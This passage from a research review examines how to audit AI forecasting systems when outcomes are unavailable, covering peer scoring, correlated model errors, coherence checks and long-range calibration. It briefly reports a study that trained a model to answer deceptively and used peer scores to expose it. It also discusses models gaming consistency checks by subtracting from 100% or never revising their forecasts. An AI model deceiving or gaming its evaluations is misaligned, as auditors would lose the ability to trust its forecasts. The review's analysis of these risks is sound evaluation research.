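*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a 2024 survey, is sceptical of settling an ordinary market on its own closing price, which it likens to a bubble with no fundamental value. The survey describes a market on whether scientific results would replicate, which organisers settled on final prices because the replications were late. The market predicted 75% of the replications correctly, but the traders had expected to be paid on the real results, so its success is no evidence that self-resolution works. Srinivasan and colleagues' design differs from such a market, but they acknowledge that tests of peer-based methods in general have been limited,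 with mixed results.

### Correcting a noisy peer report

A peer's report can also serve as an outcome with a known error rate. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) shows how to remove the resulting bias. Let S(1) be a forecast's Brier score if the event happened and S(0) its score if it didn't, and suppose the peer is wrong with probability e in either case. If the peer reports Yes, the forecast gets:

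Surrogate score = [(1 − e)S(1) − eS(0)] / (1 − 2e)

If the peer reports No, S(1) and S(0) swap. For a forecast of 80% and a peer who is wrong 20% of the time, the score is −0.16 if the peer reports Yes and 0.84 if the peer reports No. If the event happened, the peer reports Yes 80% of the time, so the average score is 0.8 × (−0.16) + 0.2 × 0.84 = 0.04, which is the Brier score the forecast would have received from the true outcome.

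The correction makes individual scores noisier. With a peer who is wrong 45% of the time, the same forecast scores either −2.66 or 3.34, depending on the peer's answer, so an auditor would need far more questions to get a usable average. A peer who is wrong half the time provides no information, and the formula divides by zero.

This method comes closest to what a calibration audit needs because it estimates the score against the real outcome instead of rewarding agreement. An auditor could use the same error rate to correct a calibration curve, as they would to account for an automated resolver's wrong answers. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes using surrogate scores for forecasts about scientific claims that would not resolve.

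Without outcomes, the auditor has to estimate the peers' error rate from how often they agree. If two peers have the same error rate e and make mistakes independently, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement on 68% of questions then implies that each is wrong 20% of the time, assuming they are right more often than not. If their mistakes are not independent, this estimate can be far off.

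### Language models make the same mistakes

To score one AI system against others, an auditor needs systems that learn different things and make independent mistakes, but language models are trained on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Auditors may therefore have more trouble finding independent systems as models improve.

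On newer legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. An auditor who used the vote as the answer key would have marked the best model's correct answers wrong on at least 6% of the questions.

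Correlation is harder to measure in forecasts than in these tests, which had known answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions. But it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for every model. If 40% of questions resolve Yes and two forecasters independently choose probabilities at random with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.86. So the 0.77 doesn't show that the models share biases. Better evidence is that all three models' forecasts were too high on average, by 7 to 14 points. Scoring the models against one another would have missed most of that error.

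Newer models also give similar forecasts. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models' probabilities for 104 football matches had an average correlation of 0.943. The average of their forecasts had a Brier score only 0.0047 better than the average model's, which implies that the models typically differed from their joint average by about four percentage points on each result. Any of these models would therefore score very well against the others, whether or not they were calibrated. Their agreement isn't necessarily a fault, since well-informed forecasters should agree to some extent.

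Peer scores can penalise the most useful forecaster. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best team of five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 made similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a specially trained model differed more from them. Grok 4 ranked third in individual accuracy, but leaving it out lowered the best team's score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1. Reciprocal scoring would have penalised Grok 4 for the differences that made it useful to the team. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because Aitchison and colleagues, who work for the forecasting company Mantic, chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it and give no confidence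 intervals.

Shared mistakes also undermine the surrogate correction. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and wrong together on 15%. They agree on 90% of questions, so an auditor who assumes their errors are independent will estimate that each is wrong only about 5% of the time. The correction will be far too small, and a third model that makes the same mistakes will look much more accurate than it is.

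Some evidence suggests that models can check one another. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement across different models was a better guide to correct answers on reasoning problems than one model's own judgement. Agreement is probably weaker evidence on yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer, than on hard mathematics problems, which have so many that models making separate mistakes will rarely agree on one. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people, though on only 31 questions. The models could also have matched the people partly by making the same mistakes.

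Giving each model different evidence may help. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that this reduces herding, and that discussion improves accuracy among different models but not among copies of one model. Copies are especially unsuitable for reciprocal scoring because each can predict the others' forecasts just by answering the question itself.

### Trials of peer scoring on models

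Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) report the most thorough trial so far in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They score a model's answer by showing it to a small "expert" model and measuring how much it helps the expert predict another model's answer, so nobody has to know the correct answer.

Researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Training it on peer scores then recovered most of the loss, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. In other tests, peer scores could distinguish honest from deceptive answers even when the answering model was over 100 times the expert's size. Language models that judged the answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

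This is good evidence that peer scores can expose a model that deceives while others answer honestly, but weaker evidence about forecasts. The 37,079 questions covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and law and had known answers, on which honest models could converge. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium when the models share the same prior beliefs, and approximately an equilibrium when the pool of models is large and varied. The proofs don't cover collusion, and they don't address mistakes that honest models share, because those aren't deception.

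A prize can motivate a person to do more research, but a score can change a model's behaviour only if someone trains the model on it or tells the model to maximise it. Qiu and colleagues found that peer scores were still informative even for models without such training. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the Bayesian truth serum in training to stop models from telling users what they want to hear, not to improve forecasts. No published trial seems to have tested peer scores on AI forecasts of long-range events.

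### What a good peer score is worth

A good peer score shows that a system agrees with the forecasters it was compared with. A system that shares their mistakes can get a perfect score and still be badly miscalibrated, as it can when scored against market prices.

The choice of panel can decide the result. In 2022, the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity up to 2100 and to predict one another's forecasts. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 1%, and the median expert at about 6%. Someone who predicted both medians exactly would have earned a perfect score without settling which group was closer to the truth. An auditor of an AI system would have to choose a panel before seeing the system's forecasts, and should prefer people with good records on other questions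 over additional language models.

The case for using such scores anyway is that outcomes arrive too late or never. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit these questions poorly because feedback is slow and good proxies are hard to find. They propose scoring people on how well they predict other people's judgements, in addition to the usual scores. The 2021 experiment gives this some support, since people scored against a panel were more accurate than people who weren't scored at all.

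Scoring against a panel that gives extinction a meaningful probability would also penalise a forecast of 0%, which scoring against outcomes never could. If an AI system forecasts 0.01% and the panel forecasts 3%, the auditor doesn't know which is right but has good reason to ask what evidence explains the difference. The auditor can also check whether the system's probabilities are consistent with each other, but no outcome will ever provide a better test.

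## Checking probabilities for coherence and sensible revision

Suppose a system forecasts many pairs of opposite claims, such as "the treaty will be in force on 1 January 2040" and "the treaty will not be in force on that day". In every pair it gives the first claim 60% and the second 50%. Exactly one claim in each pair will come true, so half of all the claims will. The average forecast is 55%, which is 5 points too high, and the auditor can prove this on the day the system makes the forecasts.

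The proof doesn't show which forecasts are wrong. If 60% of the first claims come true, the 60% forecasts are perfectly calibrated and the 50% forecasts are 10 points too high. If only half come true, the 50% forecasts are calibrated instead.

The auditor can also improve the forecasts without knowing anything about treaties. Lowering both by 5 points, to 55% and 45%, reduces the sum of their squared errors by 0.005 whether or not the treaty is in force. In general, if forecasts of two opposite outcomes add up to 1 + g, subtracting g/2 from each reduces the sum of their squared errors by g²/2.

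If some pairs add up to 110% and others to 90%, the errors cancel in the overall average. The auditor can then sort the pairs by their totals. Sorting uses only the forecasts, so half the claims in each group will still come true.

### Related questions and a guaranteed profit

The rule about opposites is one of ten that Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned into automatic tests in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They started with 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 written from news articles, all about events after the models' training cutoffs. GPT-4o wrote the opposite of a question A, and combined two questions A and B into new ones such as "A and B" or "B, if A happens". A language model rated how relevant A and B were to each other, to avoid pairing unrelated questions. Another check rejected groups whose questions didn't have the intended logical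 relation. The forecaster under test answered each question separately.

To compare violations of different rules, Paleka and colleagues imagine a bettor who trades at the stated probabilities. Moving a claim's price from p to r pays the bettor ln(r/p) if the claim comes true and ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. The violation is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee. For opposite claims with forecasts p and q, it is:

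Violation = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

With forecasts of 60% and 50%, the bettor moves the prices to about 55% and 45% and gains 0.010 either way. The payments are differences in logarithmic score, so the auditor can guarantee in advance that the new prices improve the pair's total logarithmic score by the amount of the violation. Paleka and colleagues count a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure, so this pair just fails. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but their violation is 0.057, because the logarithmic score penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily.

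### Do inconsistent forecasters score worse later?

Paleka and colleagues ran the tests on eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and compared the violations with Brier scores on the original questions. A positive correlation in the table means that more inconsistent forecasters had worse Brier scores. The last column gives the failure rate on platform questions for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024.

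| Rule | Requirement | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions | o1-mini's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% |
| Paraphrase | Same probability for the same question reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at most P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% |
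| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A if B)P(B) + P(A if not B)P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% |
| All ten rules combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

The conditional rule's correlation of 0.92 is impressive, but it is the highest of 40 (ten rules, two sets of questions and two measures of violation). Models that are better at one task also tend to be better at others. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, correlated at 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores on the two sets of questions. All ten rules combined predicted forecasting accuracy only slightly better than MMLU did. The conditional rule predicted it clearly better than MMLU on both sets, perhaps because no simple trick, such as subtracting from 100, makes the rule's three probabilities consistent.

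These correlations concern accuracy rather than calibration, and they cover only a few models from 2024. Paleka and colleagues also left out forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25.

### Newer models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found similar results with 15 models. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, they showed each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 events about the next day's return, each in a separate session. The events were four ranges of returns and every combination of them. A "Dutch book" is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens, and they calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee for each unit staked. This profit equals the smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts coherent, where an adjustment's size is the largest change to any one probability. In the treaty example it is 0.05, because both forecasts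 have to fall by 5 percentage points.

The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, which means the first model's probabilities needed to move by at most about 0.2 percentage points and the second's by about 20. The 15 models' Brier scores were much closer together, between 0.197 and 0.216. The rankings by profit and by Brier score largely agreed (rank correlation 0.91), though some models' training data may have included the outcomes, which could have improved their Brier scores. Coherence was also easier to measure precisely. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in coherence but only 32 in Brier score.

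A model that is coherent on one prompt may be incoherent on another. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence tenfold. Adding a real news headline also increased it considerably, which matters for systems that read news before forecasting.

Forecasts of real events can be far less coherent than GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search on 243 market questions and 1,344 data questions from ForecastBench. The model's probabilities for a question and its opposite typically summed to about 22 points above or below 100% (the square root of the average squared gap). By the g²/2 formula, an auditor could have guaranteed an improvement of about 0.012 in the average Brier score over the questions and their opposites. The forecasts on the original questions had a Brier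 score of 0.152, so the auditor could have proved a substantial error before any question resolved.

Somewhat less than half of the inconsistency was noise between runs. Averaging ten runs for each question cut violations of the adding-up rules by 42%. If noise had been the only cause, the cut would have been about 90%, because averaging ten independent runs removes nine tenths of the squared noise. The rest of the inconsistency persisted from run to run. Separate searches probably caused some of it, since the model could find different evidence for a question and its opposite.

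### Repairs that help and repairs that don't

Paleka and colleagues tried to use the guaranteed profit to improve forecasts. Their system asked GPT-4o-mini a question and related ones, then changed the answers to the probabilities the bettor would have chosen. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent under the rules used to adjust them, but they were not reliably more consistent under other rules or more accurate.

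This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which applies to the whole group of questions. In the treaty example, the repair lowers the 60% forecast to 55%. If 60% was right, the repair makes that forecast worse and improves only the forecast for the opposite claim, which the user may not care about.

Yuan and colleagues make the same point with an election. A system gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. This is impossible because any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% for both. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, this change improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, it moves the first forecast from the correct 40% to 45%.

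Their solution is to look at the reasons behind each forecast. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions and to correct the forecasts. The training gave about equal weight to accuracy on known outcomes, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts. The table compares this with other repairs:

| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of the adding-up rules |
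|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Standard recalibration curve for all forecasts | +1.7% | +28% |

The untrained model made the forecasts perfectly consistent but less accurate. The trained model improved both consistency and accuracy, though most of its gain in accuracy depended on seeing the reasoning. Without the reasoning, it improved the Brier score by only 2.7%. But it learned from real outcomes, so its success doesn't show that consistency alone improves forecasts. GPT-5.1 also searched the web with date filters, and when other researchers tested such filters on other search engines, later information got through. The trained model could have learned to recognise any leaked evidence in the reasoning and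 give it more weight.

Its Brier score improved by 20% on the negated questions, about twice as much as on the originals, so some of the 22-point gap probably came from poor answers to the negated wording. Users who never ask the negated question wouldn't encounter that error.

### How much a forecast should move

For forecasts that change over time, the counterpart of the expected-evidence rule is what statisticians call the martingale property. If a forecaster uses information correctly, its current forecast equals the probability-weighted average of its possible future forecasts. So if a system's forecast will predictably rise from 50% to 70% once a court has ruled, whatever the ruling, it should already be 70%.

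Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derived a test from it that requires no outcomes. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If news changes a forecast from p to r, then:

(r − p)² − [p(1 − p) − r(1 − r)] = (2p − 1)(p − r)

The left side is the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty. On the right, 2p − 1 is fixed before the news arrives, and p − r averages zero by the martingale property, so their product also averages zero. The expected sum of squared changes over any period therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

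For example, the chance of two heads in two coin tosses starts at 25%. After the first toss, it either drops to 0% and stays there or rises to 50%, in which case the second toss moves it to 0% or 100%. The squared changes add up to 1/16 in the first case and 5/16 in the second. The cases are equally likely, so the average is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

Now take a forecast that goes from 50% to 70%, then 40%, then 60%:

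| Revision | Squared change | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 70% to 40% | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.12 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

The forecast moved a lot and ended up almost as uncertain as it began. But one such path doesn't prove that the revisions were unreasonable, because real news sometimes points one way and then the other. In the working-paper version, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) prove that a single path from 50% to a final answer is suspicious at the 5% level if its squared changes add up to more than about 2.07. Their numerical calculations suggest that the true threshold is closer to 1.31. They also show that no single path can be suspicious for moving too little.

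An average over many independent questions is much more informative. If the squared changes clearly exceed the fall in uncertainty on average, the forecaster is probably overreacting to news, and if they are smaller, it is probably underreacting. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the test only when the squared changes in the whole dataset add up to at least 3, which would take about 18 paths like the one above. They applied it to forecasts from earlier research, made by over 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that the forecasts moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified.

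The test cannot detect predictable revisions from a forecast of 50%, because 2p − 1 is zero there. A system that always moved from 50% to 75% would pass, although anyone could predict its revisions. Overreaction to some news can also cancel underreaction to other news. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* suggests a remedy, which is to test whether excess movement depends on the strength of the news, using a measure of strength known in advance.

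For an AI system, the auditor also has to allow for noise. If a system's daily forecasts vary randomly by about 3 points around a stable value, each revision adds about 0.0018 to the sum of squared changes, or 0.18 over 100 days, even without news. This noise is a real fault because users receive the noisy forecasts, but it isn't overreaction. Averaging several runs for each day helps to separate noise from overreaction. The model version must also stay the same along each path, or a software update will look like a response to news.

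Surprisingly-early bias can distort this test too. In the example of correct 30% ten-year forecasts with a constant hazard, forecasts for events that haven't happened after two years should have fallen to about 25%. An auditor who checked only these open questions would find too little movement and suspect underreaction. Including the 6.9% of events that did happen, whose forecasts jumped to 100%, brings the average excess back to zero.

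### How language models revise their forecasts

Studies have found language models both overreacting and underreacting to new information. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, asked six small models for forecasts before and after showing them a news item. They compared the changes with those in the Metaculus crowd's forecasts on 1,613 pairs of questions and news items, and conclude that models often move in the right direction but not far enough.

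The first half of that conclusion is generous. The models' stated probabilities moved in the same direction as the crowd's (up, down or unchanged) only 22% to 35% of the time, while picking one of the three at random would match a third of the time. When asked directly which way the news should move the forecast, the best model was right 49% of the time. The models also had to answer on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't express a change of two or three percentage points, which would make them look unresponsive. Showing them all the earlier news as well mostly made the larger models worse. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about leading systems.

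Experiments with number series found the opposite error. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), Qwen3-32B overreacted to recent values when predicting the next ones in all six kinds of random series tested. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) found the same human-like error in smaller models, while the forecasts of large advanced models were mostly close to rational. Neither experiment tested event probabilities, but the difference between smaller and larger models is a reason not to apply results from small models to leading systems.

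*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turns the martingale property into a score. A judge model, GPT-4o, reads another model's written reasoning and estimates that model's probability at each stage. The paper then fits a line predicting the change in probability from the earlier probability. The slope of this line is the score, and it should be zero. A positive score means that high probabilities tend to rise further and low ones tend to fall further, so the model's reasoning reinforces its initial view.

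For step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. On forecasting questions it averaged 0.037. At that rate, a model that starts at 80% on one question and 20% on another moves the two probabilities about 2 points further apart with each step of reasoning. Scores further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores.

That is reasonable evidence that reasoning can make models too confident, but it concerns how they respond to their own arguments rather than to news. A positive score also doesn't prove that the final forecast is wrong, because a model that began too cautiously and reasoned its way to a calibrated forecast would also score positive. He and colleagues tested older models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and left responses to outside evidence for future work.

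### What a pass or a failure proves

If the probabilities a system gives on the same day badly violate a coherence rule, at least one of them must be wrong, provided the questions really are related as the rule assumes. This holds whatever happens, so the check works even for claims about human extinction or an untried policy, where no outcome could ever reveal the error.

Failing a revision test is weaker evidence because the result depends on what news happened to arrive. The fault can also lie in the first forecast rather than in the revisions. A system that starts at 90% when 50% is right will usually have to come down, and the test counts that drop as excess movement even if the system handles every piece of news correctly.

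Passing these checks proves very little about calibration. A system that gives 90% to events that happen half the time, and 10% to their opposites, passes the negation test. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. A system that never changes its forecasts passes the movement test while the questions stay open, and its Martingale Score is zero. As Paleka and colleagues note, a forecaster that says 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence rules, though it fails the conditional rule because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

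### Training on the checks

Developers could train models to pass these tests, but this might make the forecasts consistent without making them accurate. Suppose the true chance in the treaty example is 50%. The system's 60% forecast is then wrong, and its 50% forecast for the opposite is right. The easiest way for the system to satisfy the negation rule is to learn to subtract its first answer from 100%. Its forecasts would then be 60% and 40%, which are consistent but both wrong by 10 points. The auditor would also lose the only sign of a problem that was visible before the outcome.

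Paleka et al. warn that a model trained for consistency could satisfy the measure without becoming more accurate. This already happened with their own repairs and with Yuan et al.'s untrained model. He et al. suggest training on the Martingale Score, but a model could reach the ideal score of zero by never revising its probabilities.

Including real outcomes in training is a partial safeguard, because it penalises a model that is consistent but wrong. Yuan and colleagues' results are encouraging for questions that resolve within weeks. For questions about 2040, only the consistency rules could guide training, unless what the model learned from short-range outcomes also applied to them.

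An auditor should therefore ask which rules the developer trained on and test others, preferably with new questions that combine several events. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an opposing AI search for questions on which the forecaster gives inconsistent probabilities. They also published 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that resolve by 2028. An auditor can run these checks now and, once the questions resolve, see whether the more consistent systems were also more accurate over several years.

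## Whether calibration on checkable questions carries over to the rest

Suppose an AI system has a good record. About 20% of the events it gave a 20% chance over the past year happened. An auditor would like to conclude that its 20% forecast of a particular war by 2050 deserves the same trust, and perhaps also its 20% forecast that a treaty would prevent that war.

Assuming that a system's calibration on checkable questions carries over to its other forecasts is justified only if events it rates at 20% happen about 20% of the time, whether they are due next month or in 2050. A record of last year's questions can't show this, because none of them are about 2050.

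### How a small error grows with time

If 100 countries each have a 1% chance of a coup in any given year and a system forecasts 2% for each, the auditor should expect one coup in a year when the forecasts imply two. That difference is too small to distinguish from luck. Over 25 years, each country's true chance of at least one coup is 22%, but a system that correctly combines its yearly figures will give 40%, an error of more than 17 points.

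A system can also forecast the next year correctly but miscalculate how risk accumulates over longer periods. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) gives the correct formula for the chance that an event with a constant yearly risk f happens within T years, which is 1 − (1 − f)<sup>T</sup>. A 1% yearly chance of nuclear war becomes 63.4% over a century. A forecaster who adds up the yearly risks gets 100%, and one who averages them gets 1%. All three methods give the same forecast for next year, so one-year questions can't show which one a system uses.

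### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Few old long-range forecasts can be scored. In a 2019 review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser found that many were too vague to judge. Others were precise but hard to check, for instance because the agency that measured the variable might no longer do so reliably.

Tetlock and colleagues had some that were precise enough. In 1988 they asked 13 forecasters how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they asked 34 forecasters a similar set of questions, along with 40 about secessions and border changes. They counted people with postgraduate training who worked on a topic as specialists in it. The last answers came due in 2022:

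| Topic and horizon | Share that happened | Specialists' Brier score | Others' Brier score | Score for always giving the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
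| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The last column is a demanding comparison, because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known how often these events would happen. Scores get worse with time on both topics, partly because more events happened, which raises the base-rate term. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' score at 25 years was still half that of the base-rate forecast. On borders, forecasters beat the base rate by a third at five years but by only about a tenth at 25. So how fast accuracy declines depends heavily on the topic.

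Calibration held up better than accuracy. Over all three horizons, the calibration error was 0.002 or 0.003 for every group on both topics, so forecasts were typically about five percentage points from the observed frequencies. The specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons came almost entirely from better discrimination (0.046 against 0.023). The average nuclear forecast's error rose from 2 points too high at five years to 6 points too high at 25, when only 12% of the events had happened. Border forecasts were about 3 points too low at both horizons.

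This is the best available evidence that calibration can last for decades, but it is weak. Forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and round small risks down, so 65% of all forecasts were 0%. Most of those were correct answers to easy questions, which keeps the calibration error low. The five nuclear events at 25 years involved only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea each counted twice, in the 1988 and 1997 questions, and India counted once. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a fair chance, and describe their method as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

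The forecasters also tended to underestimate how risk accumulates. Most of those who gave an event at least a 10% chance over five years gave it a lower chance over 10 and 25 years than the formula implies. This can accidentally improve calibration, because a five-year forecast that is too high leads to smaller errors later if the longer-range forecasts barely rise.

A good record may also depend on a single event not happening. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had used one before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 over the 10-year and 25-year questions against 0.73 for the others. Their better record makes little difference at the longest horizon, because the two groups' 100-year forecasts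 were almost the same, at 40% and 42%.

### Why distant questions can look easier

Data from forecasting websites seem to show that people forecast distant events just as well as near ones. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav analysed about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record predictions. The correlation between a forecast's Brier score and the time until the question resolved was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook. On PredictionBook, forecasts made over five years ahead even scored better (0.140) than those made within a year (0.162).

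Long-range forecasts can score better than short-range ones because people ask different questions about the distant future. A forecast that Iceland has a 1% chance of building nuclear weapons within ten years will almost certainly score better than a forecast of a 60% chance of rain tomorrow. When niplav compared forecasts on the same question, those made closer to its resolution were generally more accurate, so the better scores don't mean that ten years is easier to foresee than a day.

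Comparing forecasts on the same question is the better way to measure the effect of time, but it can't show whether a system can handle the kinds of question that people ask only about the distant future, or how far ahead forecasts remain useful. niplav fitted two curves to the Metaculus data to estimate when forecasts on a typical question would become no better than guessing. One gave an average of 4.4 years and the other about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> years.

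Calibration on Metaculus and PredictionBook seems to worsen as questions take longer to resolve, since events happened less often than forecast and the gap grew with the time to the answer. But these analyses measured time to the actual answer rather than to the scheduled date, which would produce this pattern even if forecasters were perfectly calibrated. The impatience that Hoga and Lehmann found on Metaculus could add to the pattern there, but it is a less likely explanation on PredictionBook, which has no rankings or prizes.

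Long questions are also scarce. In March 2023, Metaculus had only eight questions with forecasts that could be scored five years before the answer.

### AI systems over weeks and months

The evidence for AI systems covers much shorter periods. In ForecastGym, every question closed within 14 days. Tao and colleagues found the same confusing pattern there as on the human forecasting sites, with every model scoring better on questions with 10 to 14 days to run than on those with 2 to 5 days. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the difference was 0.057. There were only 21 of the shorter questions, and they may have been harder. On any given question, the models' scores hardly improved as the event approached, probably because their searches missed much of the useful information.

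Differences between systems may also be hard to see on questions that resolve soon. *LEAP* (2026) compares a method that builds a forecast from separately estimated likelihoods with one that produces it all at once. The first method's advantage grew on all four reported measures as the horizon lengthened from 7 to 30 to 60 days. An auditor who tested both only on 7-day questions would have underestimated the difference at 60 days.

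The clearest measurements of calibration by horizon come from AI models that forecast series of numbers, such as electricity demand. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compares short, medium and long tasks on the same data. The calibration error at the worst point in the forecast more than doubled from the short tasks to the long ones, but this increase didn't show up in an average over all the points. These models don't reason about events as language models do, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the result is another reason to draw a separate calibration curve for each horizon.

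Some forecasters believe that people still forecast better than AI over periods of years. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the questions resolved so far favour AI because they are mostly short-range and rich in data, while the long-range ones that need more judgement are still open. That is a fair description of the record, but open questions are not evidence of a human lead, and Good Judgment sells human forecasts. The human record over decades consists of little more than the study by Tetlock and colleagues, and AI has no such record yet, so nobody knows which is better over long periods.

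### Conditional and causal questions

Calibration can fail to carry over to a new kind of question even when the horizon stays the same. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems did worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in FRI's test, and they seemed not to fully understand what a conditional forecast was. The experts it interviewed expect gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump, and FRI is working on a benchmark to measure it. Other evidence is scarce. The June 2026 LessWrong post *world modeling the us vs anthropic standoff on claude fable* reported that its author, who had studied forecast accuracy for years, knew of no evaluation of conditional forecasts.

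The most useful conditional forecasts are often the hardest to check, because they concern unlikely decisions. In FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, Claude Opus 5 put the chance of a US law pausing advanced AI training before the end of 2026 at 1.5%. It gave a 62% chance of an AI accident causing over $1 billion in damage if the law passed and 8% if it didn't. If the 1.5% is right, an auditor would need about 67 independent questions like this to expect one in which the unlikely condition occurs and the forecast that depends on it can be checked.

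Even a large set of answers wouldn't show what the law would do. Claude Opus 5 explained that such a law would probably follow a major shock, which would also make expensive accidents more likely. In an invented example, a shock has a 10% chance of happening. If it happens, the law has a 30% chance of passing and an accident has an 80% chance of happening. If it doesn't, those chances are 1% and 5%. The law has no effect on accidents. A perfectly calibrated system would then forecast a 63% chance of an accident if the law passes and 10% if it doesn't. A policymaker who mistook the difference for the law's effect would conclude that the law makes accidents six times as likely.

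Adding the shock to the condition solves the problem in this example. The system would forecast 80% with a shock and 5% without one, whether or not the law passes, correctly showing no effect. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI systems could do this with ten such variables, which would be too tedious for people. But ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, only one of which will happen, so nearly all the forecasts would remain unchecked. The result would also be wrong if the list left out an important common cause.

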